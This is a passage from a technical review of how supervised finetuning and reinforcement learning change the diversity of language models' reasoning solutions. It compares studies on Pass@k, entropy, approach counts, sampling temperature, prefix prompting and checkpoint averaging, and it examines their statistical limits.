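| GEM | 38.5 | 20.6% | 32.7% | 40.9% | 55.5% |
| SED-SFT | 35.6 | 22.0% | 37.7% | 42.3% | 57.2% |

DFT is the clearest case of a narrow model that gains little from RL. It had the least varied responses and the highest accuracy after SFT, but the lowest accuracy after RL on both models. GEM doesn't fit this pattern, because its responses were more varied than cross-entropy's but its accuracy after RL was still lower. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, both GEM and DFT had higher accuracy than cross-entropy after RL. The two comparisons used different models, SFT data and RL problems, so whether these losses help seems to depend on the setting.

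SED-SFT's advantage over cross-entropy is small and sensitive to its settings. Of six combinations tested on the Llama model, two ended below cross-entropy and two were within 0.1 points of it. The main result uses the best of the six, chosen by the same benchmark average it reports, which probably overstates the gain.

### Selecting varied solutions

A developer can also keep the ordinary SFT loss and change the data. Zhang and colleagues, whose September 2026 study compared one teacher with twelve, also selected solutions directly for variety. Fixed rules label the reasoning steps in each solution and turn their frequency, position and order into a vector. To build a diverse dataset, they group these vectors into clusters and, within each cluster, repeatedly add the solution farthest from those already chosen. They build an equally large dataset of similar solutions by taking those close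 to the centre of one dense region. Both datasets come from the same pool, and the models trained on them go through the same RL.

The largest comparison used Olmo 3 7B and RLVE, a collection of automatically generated puzzles with answer checkers. After RL, the model with diverse SFT data scored 16.9 points higher on Pass@8 than the other model on puzzle types that were in RL but not in SFT. In total, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, while the other model solved 53 that it missed. It also did better on puzzles harder than any in training. RL on the same puzzles therefore did not make up for the difference in SFT data.

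Diverse selection also helped when a single teacher, a Qwen3 model, wrote all the candidate solutions, raising average Pass@8 after RL by 3.4 to 6.2 points on ten mathematics benchmarks. This comparison isolates the effect of diversity better, because the source and number of examples stayed the same. But Zhang and colleagues ran each comparison only once, and the RL runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps, so the gap might shrink with longer training.

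Comparing against deliberately similar data also exaggerates what a developer could expect to gain, because ordinary datasets aren't that narrow. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with random selection and four other selection methods on three public collections of reasoning solutions. Their method had the higher average score after RL in every comparison, by 1.2% to 10.8% in relative terms. For a baseline score of 50%, that would be a gain of 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points.

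Diverse SFT data may help by giving GRPO more groups that mix correct and wrong responses, as the comparison of Olmo 3 7B checkpoints before RL suggested. Before any SFT, the model gave such a mix on 51.6% of the same 64 problems. SFT on diverse solutions raised this share and SFT on similar ones lowered it, but each by only two or three problems.

Zhang and colleagues also measured variety after RL, which few of these experiments did. On the RLVE puzzles, correct responses from the Qwen3 models with diverse SFT data differed more in wording than those from the models with similar data, by 15% at 1.7 billion parameters and 17% at 4 billion. So RL had not made the narrower models' responses equally varied. The measure compares pairs of adjacent words, so it can't show whether the responses used different strategies. It also covers only the models after RL, which leaves unknown whether RL increased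 or reduced the variety of either model.

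## Cases in which RL did not narrow the model

In several experiments, RL left a model's diversity about the same or raised it slightly. In the best-documented case, the open model family Olmo 3, RL restored a small part of the diversity that earlier training had removed. Other studies found that Pass@k did not decline during RL, or that RL brought back abilities lost in SFT. RL therefore does not always narrow a model, but few of these results concern the number of different ways a model solves a problem.

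### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Olmo 3's developers released the model after every stage of training, which allowed Karouzos and colleagues to compare 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. Three lines of training start from the same base model:

- Think: SFT on 2.3 million reasoning solutions by two teachers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.
- Instruct: a second round of SFT that starts from the Think model after its SFT and uses 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by DPO and the same kind of RL.
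- RL-Zero: RL directly on the base model, in six versions with different rewards or training lengths.

They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics and code to summaries and stories, and measured the average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt. The table gives this distance as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
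| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

RL added 4 points of diversity in the Think line and removed 5 in the Instruct line. The gain in the Think line roughly offset the loss from DPO, so the model ended up about as narrow as it was after SFT. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the Think model's embedding distance was 0.120 after SFT, 0.104 after DPO and 0.117 after RL, compared with 0.323 for the base model.

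The gains were also uneven. They were largest on one set of news summaries (11 points), on the HumanEval code benchmark and on two instruction-following tasks (9 points each). There was no gain on GSM8K and a 1-point gain on algebra problems from MATH. The bandit analysis, which predicts no systematic recovery under GRPO, assumes that every response is either right or wrong, so it doesn't apply to summaries.

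Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had so little diversity left that RL could hardly reduce it further, while the Instruct model still had some to lose. They also suggest that the absence of a KL penalty let the policy recover responses that SFT and DPO had suppressed. Neither explanation was tested directly, because no run added a KL penalty or applied RL straight after SFT. Each line also comes from a single training run, so a 4-point change could be chance.

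### The same models, correct responses only

The headline percentages mix correct and wrong responses. The next table gives the embedding distance among correct responses alone, for tasks with checkable answers.

| Task | Base | Think SFT | Think DPO | Think RL | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.135 | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.137 | 0.074 |
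| MATH algebra | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.057 |
| MATH geometry | 0.145 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.091 | 0.140 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.333 | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| MBPP (code) | 0.196 | 0.058 | 0.067 | 0.064 | 0.098 | 0.059 | 0.058 |

The two MATH rows are the best evidence in this study that RL can widen the correct set after SFT. In the Think line, RL closed 9% of the remaining gap to the base model on algebra and 14% on geometry, and both ended above their post-SFT levels. RL had almost no effect on GSM8K.

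The gain in diversity on code disappears when only correct programs are compared, using measures suited to code. On HumanEval, the distance between all the Think model's programs rose from 0.081 to 0.117 during RL. Among correct programs, the distance measured by an embedding model built for code fell slightly, from 0.130 to 0.126, and the difference between syntax trees also fell. On MBPP, the code-specific distance fell from 0.162 to 0.130. RL did raise the Think model's Pass@16 on MBPP from 52.8% to 58.0%, above the 53.6% it reached after SFT, so the model solved more problems even though its correct programs varied less.

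The clearest case of narrowing is the Instruct model on GSM8K. RL nearly halved the distance between correct responses while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, so the removal of wrong answers can't explain the loss of diversity.

A second round of SFT on new data restored more diversity than RL did. In the Instruct line, it recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think SFT had removed, whereas RL in the Think line recovered roughly 5% of the total loss. On MATH geometry, the second SFT brought the distance among correct responses almost back to the base model's level. Accuracy fell from 50% to 26%, but Pass@16 rose from 59.5% to 61.0%. The new data came from several models and contained no reasoning traces, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety in the data.

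These measurements also cover only the final answers. Karouzos and colleagues deleted the Think models' reasoning before comparing responses, so two responses that used different methods could count as near-identical if their final explanations were alike. To check whether the reasoning format caused the narrowing, they made the Think models answer without reasoning. On mathematics, the answers were as similar to one another as before, or more similar. They report that diversity didn't recover on any task, but in their figures the diversity of Reddit post summaries rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, while the quality of those summaries fell sharply.

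### RL without SFT

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but most of them learned little. Their accuracy on GSM8K was 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Training that changed the models so little would have preserved their diversity even if the algorithm tends to reduce it.

One of the six, a version trained for longer on code, did improve greatly, from 18% to 66% accuracy on HumanEval. The embedding distance rose slightly over all its programs, from 0.411 to 0.439, but fell among correct programs, from 0.123 to 0.071. The two figures for correct programs cover different sets of problems, because the base model solved far fewer, but they are not evidence that correct solutions stay as varied after large gains from RL.

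### Pass@k with few samples

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested for the fall in Pass@k that Dang and colleagues had reported and did not find it consistently. They compared three RL-trained models with their common starting point, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had finetuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the change in percentage points.

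| RL model | Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | AIME 2024 | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| DeepScaleR | AIME 2025 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| DeepScaleR | AMC23 | +6.1 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought | AIME 2024 | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| II-Thought | AIME 2025 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| II-Thought | AMC23 | +6.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | AIME 2024 | +1.5 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
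| Open-RS3 | AIME 2025 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| Open-RS3 | AMC23 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, Pass@10 rose in seven of the nine comparisons and fell in the other two. Pass@1 rose in both of those two, which contradicts their claim that Pass@k fell only where Pass@1 also fell.

These changes are too small to support firm conclusions. The AIME benchmarks have 30 problems each and AMC23 has 40, so one problem is worth 3.3 or 2.5 points. In the same study, Pass@1 varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Averaging over ten seeds, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that only DeepScaleR improved reliably on its starting point. The other two models are therefore weak evidence about how successful RL affects diversity. DeepScaleR's gain was smaller at Pass@10 than at Pass@1 on every benchmark, which is consistent with sharpening.

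(The comparison included a fourth model, s1.1-7B, whose Pass@10 rose by 10 to 14 points. It was trained with SFT, not RL, so it is another example of SFT that adds correct solutions.)

The largest difference from studies that found a decline is the number of samples. Suppose RL raises the success rate from 10% to 30% on 60% of the problems, and lowers it from 1% to 0.1% on the rest. The average scores then change as follows:

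- Pass@1 rises from 6% to 18%.
- Pass@10 rises from 43% to 59%.
- Pass@1000 falls from 100% to 85%.

A test with ten samples would find an improvement, although RL has made 40% of the problems ten times harder for the model.

Wu and colleagues allowed far more attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem. Their main example, ProRL, is a long RL run from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems at least once and the RL model 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks totaling 1,547 problems, a later version of ProRL lost 62 problems that the starting model could solve and gained 9 that it could not. Losses also exceeded gains for every other RL model they tested, though for some the difference was only a few problems.

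Some of the problems a model appears to lose during RL may never have been solved properly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that makes thousands of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and this is more likely when its wrong answers are more varied. Pass@k can therefore overstate what RL removes when k is large, and can miss the loss entirely when k is 10 or less.

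The effect of RL also depends on the starting model. DeepSeek's finetuned models had learned a wide range of solutions from DeepSeek-R1, whereas Dang and colleagues started PPO from small models that they had finetuned for many epochs on short solutions. RL also caused no visible loss in Matsutani and colleagues' cluster counts for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, or in Aphale and Liu's DeepSeek-Coder runs. Where RL did not narrow the model, it preserved existing diversity, which is easier than restoring diversity that SFT had removed.

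### Abilities that return during RL

RL can reverse some damage from SFT. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) studies out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, or accuracy on problems that differ systematically from the training problems. In the main task, the model is given four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test.

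An 11-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT, at checkpoint 140, then declined while its accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Jin and colleagues started PPO from many SFT checkpoints. PPO regained some of the lost accuracy only when started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and it generally didn't exceed the earlier peak.

They repeated the sweep with GRPO on Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives some of the checkpoints.

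| SFT checkpoint | Training rule, before RL | Training rule, after RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 20.6% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 500 | 32.1% | 32.9% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 47.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| 1,100 | 57.3% | 63.3% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
| 1,200 | 61.1% | 60.3% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 73.1% | 12.8% | 9.8% |

GRPO raised accuracy under the new rule when training started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when training started from any of the five later ones. The best accuracy after RL, 19.7%, only matched what the model had already reached at checkpoint 100. With 234 test hands, each figure has a standard error of about 2 to 3 percentage points, so the consistent direction of the changes is better evidence than any single change.

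Jin and colleagues attribute the limited range to the balance between successes and failures. But checkpoints 1,100 and 1,200 had similar average accuracy before RL and opposite outcomes after it. This may be because the later checkpoints solved some hands every time and others never, which would leave few groups with both successes and failures.

Their explanation of the recovery does involve alternative solutions, which many hands have. For example, four sixes make 24 as 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 or as 6 × 6 − 6 − 6. The RL checker accepts every valid formula, so RL could bring back those that SFT suppressed. But the experiments measure how often the model succeeds, not how many different formulas it finds for a hand, so a model that always gives the same valid formula for each hand would score 100%.

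A second experiment measured accuracy and coverage separately, which distinguishes them more directly. Jin and colleagues finetuned two Qwen models on a public set of reasoning solutions, then trained them on mathematics with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They measured OOD accuracy on six benchmarks of other abilities, such as science knowledge, instruction following and safety. For mathematics, they measured both single-attempt accuracy and coverage, using Pass@k with k between 4 and 16 depending on the benchmark.

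| Model | Measure | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | OOD accuracy | 55.3% | 51.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics, single attempt | 36.5% | 37.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics, Pass@k | 59.7% | 62.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | OOD accuracy | 46.4% | 42.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Mathematics, single attempt | 26.7% | 25.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Mathematics, Pass@k | 48.5% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

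For the larger model, RL recovered most of the OOD accuracy lost in SFT and raised single-attempt accuracy in mathematics by 5.4 points, but it raised Pass@k by only 0.4 points. RL made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve in a few attempts, but hardly expanded the set of such problems. SFT had not reduced Pass@k, so the model lost and then regained general ability rather than coverage of mathematical solutions.

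### Entropy of tokens and of answers

A rise in token-level entropy during RL can look like a recovery of diversity. Wu and colleagues measured both token-level entropy and the entropy of the final answers, using 32 samples per problem on five mathematics benchmarks.

| RL model | Accuracy | Token-level entropy | Answer-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
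| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

Token-level entropy and answer-level entropy moved in opposite directions in the ProRL and DAPO runs. The two 7-billion-parameter models started from the same checkpoint, and the one with lower token-level entropy after RL had higher answer-level entropy. Token-level entropy is therefore a poor measure of how varied a model's answers are.

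Wu and colleagues interpret the fall in answer-level entropy as convergence on fewer solutions, but higher accuracy produces such a fall by itself. If a problem has one right answer, which the model gives with probability p, then

answer-level entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) · (entropy of the wrong answers).

Suppose the wrong answers are spread evenly over eight values. With natural logarithms, the answer-level entropy falls from 1.73 at p = 0.5 to 0.92 at p = 0.8, although the errors are as varied as before. This measure also can't show whether RL removed or restored any correct methods, because they all lead to the same final answer.

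### Phrasing and approach

Comparing the text of correct solutions depends heavily on wording, though it seems to avoid this problem. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes surface-level diversity from approach-level diversity. Two correct solutions take different approaches if they use different mathematical tools (algebra or geometry, say), set the problem up differently, or view it from a different perspective, such as coordinates instead of a purely geometric argument.

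Lee and colleagues asked 17 people with engineering-related degrees to label 80 pairs of correct solutions as the same approach or different ones. Each pair received two labels, which matched 80% of the time. Word overlap and embedding distance often did not match these labels. Solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, such as the restated conditions and the format of the answer. Changes in wording or notation also increase the measured distance without changing the approach. When the researchers reworded solutions slightly, pairs with the same approach ended up farther apart than unaltered pairs with different approaches.

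GPT-5.2 sorted correct solutions into groups so that approaches could be counted at scale. It matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. On the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, it differed from them only twice, so most of its mismatches were on pairs that the annotators also disagreed about. The main conclusions held with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether existing measures give a higher score to the set of solutions with more approaches. Most did so when comparing one approach with two, but they did much worse when comparing two with three or three with four. The measures included embedding distance, the share of distinct equations and the step-by-step comparison that Ju and colleagues had used to select SFT data. The small increases in embedding distance on Olmo 3's MATH problems could therefore come from more varied wording alone.

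Counting approaches directly gave a different result for RL than measuring Pass@k did. Lee and colleagues used problems that have at least three approaches and estimated how many appear, on average, among 16 correct solutions to a problem.

| Model | Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Before RL | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | After GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
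| Qwen2.5-7B | Before RL | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After GRPO | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |

GRPO raised Pass@32 on both models but reduced the number of approaches on both. Judged by Pass@k alone, these runs would count as cases in which RL didn't narrow the model. The count of approaches always uses 16 correct solutions, so higher accuracy alone doesn't raise it. But the count can barely change while the policy becomes much less balanced between approaches. With two approaches, 16 solutions contain both almost every time at a 50/50 split and 97% of the time at 80/20.

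This comparison has no SFT stage, so it can't show whether RL brings back approaches that SFT removed. Testing that would require making the same count before SFT, after SFT and after RL. Karouzos and colleagues followed a model through all these stages but compared only the text of its final answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues and Jin and colleagues measured only accuracy and Pass@k.

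## What is still in the weights and how to reach it before RL

Training can't strictly erase a solution, because no response has a probability of exactly zero. The practical question is how much help a model needs to produce a solution it has stopped sampling. Raising the sampling temperature helps little. Supplying the first step of a solution often works, and so does returning to an earlier checkpoint or averaging its weights with those of a later one. Averaging is the most useful of these for training because it widens the range of responses the model samples before RL begins.

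### Hotter sampling

The simplest test is to sample from the same weights at a higher temperature. When Dang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5, Gemma-2-2B's solutions to GSM8K problems became more varied, and fewer problems had an error rate near 0 or 1. But the model's average accuracy fell.

Raising the temperature flattens every token's distribution, including those where only one token is right. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model chooses between two methods with probabilities of 90% and 10%, then has to get 20 tokens right, each with a probability of 99% and one wrong alternative. It reaches a correct solution by the rarer method 8.2% of the time. At a temperature of 1.5, the model chooses that method 19% of the time but gets each later token right only 95.5% of the time, so its chance of a correct solution by the rarer method falls from 8.2% to 7.5%.

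Many correct answers that ordinary sampling misses are nevertheless among the model's most likely ones. Dang and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with an oracle that knows how often the model gives each final answer, though not which one is correct. The oracle guesses the k most frequent answers and never repeats one. The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. (The paper's main text attributes some of the same scores to Gemma-2-2B.)

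| SFT checkpoint | Decoding | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each score | Ordinary | 0.565 | 0.666 | 0.760 |
| Best for each score | Oracle | 0.760 | 0.832 | 0.901 |
| Last | Ordinary | 0.547 | 0.648 | 0.737 |
| Last | Oracle | 0.730 | 0.814 | 0.878 |

The oracle does better because it never guesses the same answer twice. If a model gives a wrong answer 85% of the time and the right one 8% of the time, four ordinary samples include the right answer only 28% of the time, while the oracle's four guesses always do. Three common rules for dropping unlikely tokens (nucleus, min-p and top-k sampling) scored within 0.4 points of ordinary sampling at the best checkpoints. The oracle isn't practical, since estimating the answer frequencies takes many samples. It also counts only answers, so it can't show whether the model retains different ways of solving a problem.

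Developers can also raise the temperature during RL so that GRPO's groups contain more of the rarer responses. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. At 0.6, entropy started very low or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and learning stagnated. At 1.0, the model learned more early on, but its entropy still fell eventually. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that too high a temperature also hinders RL, because rewards start low. As a rule of thumb, it recommends a temperature that keeps entropy at about 0.3.

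*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that sampling the SFT data at a higher temperature did not improve the reward after RL. A Qwen2.5-32B teacher wrote the answers to 4,500 health prompts. Raising its temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and letting it sample less likely tokens gave the finetuned model higher entropy, but after 200 steps of RL the reward was 0.709, compared with 0.711 for the model finetuned on the ordinary data.

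### Supplying the first step

If a model can finish a solution when given its opening, training has made the model less likely to choose that solution but has not destroyed its ability to carry it out. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure coverage, the fraction of these that appear in 320 samples. They grouped the solutions by opening, meaning the first number and operation. For example, some solutions that make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 open with "4 ×" and others with "5 −".

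Coverage fell as Pass@1 rose in two RL runs, one with PPO on Qwen2.5-3B and one with GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, Pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285 while coverage fell from 0.337 to 0.111. Coverage also halved on the 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both steps, so unsolved problems don't fully explain the decline. Between steps 25 and 450 of the GRPO run, Pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429 while coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

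Most of the narrowing occurred before the first arithmetic operator. Zhou and Li took valid solutions from the solver and compared their log-probabilities at steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run. Tokens before the first operator lost an average of 4.50 nats each, while later tokens lost 0.28. The opening is short, but it accounted for 8.5 of the 11.6 nats lost in total, or about three quarters.

They then gave the model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and measured how often it reached a valid solution.

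| Run | Step | Without the opening | With the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50 | 0.009 | 0.113 |
| PPO | 275 | 0.018 | 0.212 |
| GRPO | 25 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| GRPO | 450 | 0.104 | 0.188 |

In the PPO test, choosing the remaining operations at random would succeed about 7% of the time, so the later model's 21% reflects real skill. But the rise from 1.8% to 21.2% probably overstates the effect, because the test prompt itself seems to have disrupted the model. Without an opening, that prompt led to a valid solution of any kind only 6% of the time, although the same checkpoint normally succeeds in 28.5% of its attempts. The GRPO model had no such problem at step 450, and its rise was much smaller, from 10.4% to 18.8%. Supplying an opening reduced that model's overall success rate from 43% to 35%, since it often forced the model away from its usual solution.

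The openings in the table were also selected without regard to whether the model had lost them. A more direct test used 28 openings that the PPO model had chosen at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. Given these openings, the model completed a matching solution 53% of the time at step 275, compared with 48% at step 50. RL had stopped the model from choosing these openings without reducing its ability to complete them. On a broader set of 276 openings that the later model never sampled, it succeeded only 8.7% of the time. Solutions that were once common are thus much easier to recover than those that were probably always rare.

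The PPO model could still solve some problems that it seemed unable to solve under ordinary sampling. At step 275, it failed to solve 33 problems that it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 samples each. When Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into its failed attempts, 23% of the continuations reached a valid solution, compared with 12% when they inserted nothing. Part of the problem was formatting, because none of the model's 320 ordinary samples on these problems contained a readable answer.

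An RL-trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also usually solved longer problems when started from a first calculation that its base model used but that it never used itself in 64 samples. It finished correctly 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500, although it could return to its usual method after the first calculation.

All of these losses arose during RL, so they are only indirect evidence about SFT. There is some reason to expect SFT to behave similarly. When a demonstration takes one path, SFT lowers the probability of the alternatives, but the training data never includes the text that would follow them. SFT can therefore change the model's ability to continue from an alternative only through shared weights. Very long SFT may still damage that ability, because the weights keep changing.

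### Solutions that earlier checkpoints found

In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models with SFT and with GRPO, and counted the problems that some checkpoint solved but the final one did not. These made up 14% to 30% of MATH-500 problems after SFT and 6% to 17% after GRPO. The figure reached 56% on GPQA, a science test, but lucky guesses may have inflated it, because GPQA is multiple choice and eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time.

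Even the MATH-500 figures may overstate how much the models forgot. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so a small change in the weights can turn a right answer into a wrong one even when the correct solution remains nearly as likely as before.

A user who has kept earlier checkpoints can split the samples between them and the final model. Suppose the final model solves a problem with probability 0.001 per attempt and an earlier one with probability 0.05. Then 64 samples from the final model include a correct solution 6% of the time, while 32 from each model include one 81% of the time. Li and colleagues split samples across eight checkpoints from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B. With 64 samples per problem, this raised the success rate over the final checkpoint alone by 13 points on AMC23, 4 points on AIME 2025 and more than 19 points on AIME 2024.

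Zhou and Li did the same with steps 50 and 275 of their PPO run, using 64 samples on 100 of the problems. Coverage rose from 0.111 to 0.211, but average accuracy per sample fell from 0.278 to 0.161 because half of the samples came from the weaker checkpoint. Dividing samples among checkpoints also doesn't change the models themselves, so it doesn't provide a single, more varied policy to start RL from.

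### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

WiSE-FT, which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, does produce a single model. They averaged a finetuned model with its pretrained version to make it more robust on unfamiliar data. Dang and colleagues adapted the method to restore diversity after SFT:

1. Finetune the model for 10 epochs and keep two checkpoints, one from the end of the first epoch (w₀) and one from late in training (w_t).
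2. Average each weight: w = ½ · w₀ + ½ · w_t.
3. Use the result like any other model. It needs no further training and costs no more to run.

On GSM8K and MATH, Dang and colleagues found a range of mixing proportions at which the averaged model had both a higher Pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher Pass@k than the early one. Equal weights generally worked well. When they averaged each later checkpoint with the early one, the averaged models' Pass@1 and Pass@k both kept rising throughout SFT. On GSM8K, raising the temperature of the ordinary checkpoints never brought their Pass@k up to that of the final averaged model.

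The method also worked for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2024. On MATH500, the averaged Gemma model did 5% to 7% better than the last checkpoint when a reward model or a majority vote picked one answer from several samples.

Averaging checkpoints can improve Pass@1 as well as Pass@8 only if they make partly different mistakes, so that one can correct the other. Reducing overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because in the linear classifier described earlier, averaging the long weight vector with the short one raises Pass@8 from 0.81 to 0.86 but lowers Pass@1 from 0.80 to 0.77, as a higher temperature would.

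Zhou and Li replaced only layers 20 to 28 of the step-275 PPO model, using the average of those layers' weights at steps 50 and 275. Coverage rose from 0.111 to 0.152, and Pass@1 did not fall (0.278 before, 0.305 after). They describe this as recovering 37% of coverage, but 37% is the increase relative to 0.111, not the share of the lost coverage that was recovered. Coverage at step 50 had been 0.337 in their larger test, so most of the loss probably remained. Still, averaging gave higher coverage than asking the model for a different method (0.125) or raising the temperature to 1.0 (0.127).

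*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) goes further by resetting a block of layers entirely to their pretrained values. In three model families, this recovered some diversity without further training. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), averaging the finetuned and pretrained weights recovered lost performance rather than lost diversity. After averaging, an image model finetuned on one set of birds improved from 71.6 to 82.3 on another set, while its score on the first barely changed (91.1 to 91.5).

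Averaging doesn't always improve both single and repeated attempts. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) interpolated between two code models that had started RL from the same SFT checkpoint, one trained for Pass@1 and the other for Pass@8. Pass@1 and Pass@100 traded off smoothly across the interpolated models, so a developer could choose a balance between them. Sampling from several of these models raised Pass@1000 by 3.5% compared with sampling from a single checkpoint.

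### GRPO from averaged weights

Dang and colleagues ran GRPO from different SFT checkpoints, and the averaged model reached a higher Pass@1 with less RL data than either the early checkpoint, which had the highest Pass@4, or the last one. The runs used another 30,000 rephrased training questions, with Gemma on GSM8K and Qwen on MATH.

These runs support averaging as preparation for RL, but they don't isolate the effect of diversity. The averaged model also started with a higher Pass@1 than the last SFT checkpoint, which could explain part of its lead. Dang and colleagues compared the three starting points by Pass@1 during RL, which doesn't show whether the averaged model's extra diversity survived.

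Other developers merge models before RL for different reasons. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) merged a base model with its SFT version mainly to restore general abilities, and says that this also gives RL more room to explore. ByteDance's *Balanced Actor Initialization* (2025) averaged two SFT models with each other and then with the pretrained model, because responses shortened sharply when PPO started from a reasoning model. Merging raised the average score after RL on nine benchmarks from 51.5 to 55.2. More than half of this gain came from one chat benchmark, and the study did not focus on diversity.

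### Repairing a model after 32 epochs of SFT

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of repairing an overtrained checkpoint. They finetuned EvoLM-4B on 100,000 mathematics examples for either 2 or 32 epochs. The longer run reduced token entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. On MATH-500, it raised Pass@1 only from 15.2% to 15.8%, while the gap between Pass@k and Pass@1 shrank from 15.3 to 11.2 points.

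GRPO then improved the 32-epoch model less than the 2-epoch one, and changed its weights less even though its gradients were larger. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of plasticity. Large gradients don't necessarily change the weights much, because Adam rescales them and because steps in different directions partly cancel.

The Rejuvenation repair method first averages the overtrained and base models equally, then looks for the neurons most responsible for overconfidence. To find them, it compares the overtrained and base models on example responses and selects the positions where their entropies differ most. It estimates how much each neuron adds to the score of the token at each position, then resets the top 1% of neurons to their base-model values. The selected tokens were mostly logical connectives rather than parts of calculations, which suggests that overconfidence was strongest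 where the model chooses how to continue its reasoning.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks of other subjects. The overall figures weight the two groups equally.

| Model at the start of RL | Overall, before RL | Overall, after RL | Mathematics, after RL | Other subjects, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 9.1% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 14.1% |
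| 32 epochs of SFT | 10.0% | 14.9% | 17.5% | 12.2% |
| 32 epochs, averaged with base | – | 17.0% | 19.3% | 14.8% |
| 32 epochs, averaged and reset | 5.4% | 17.5% | 19.7% | 15.3% |

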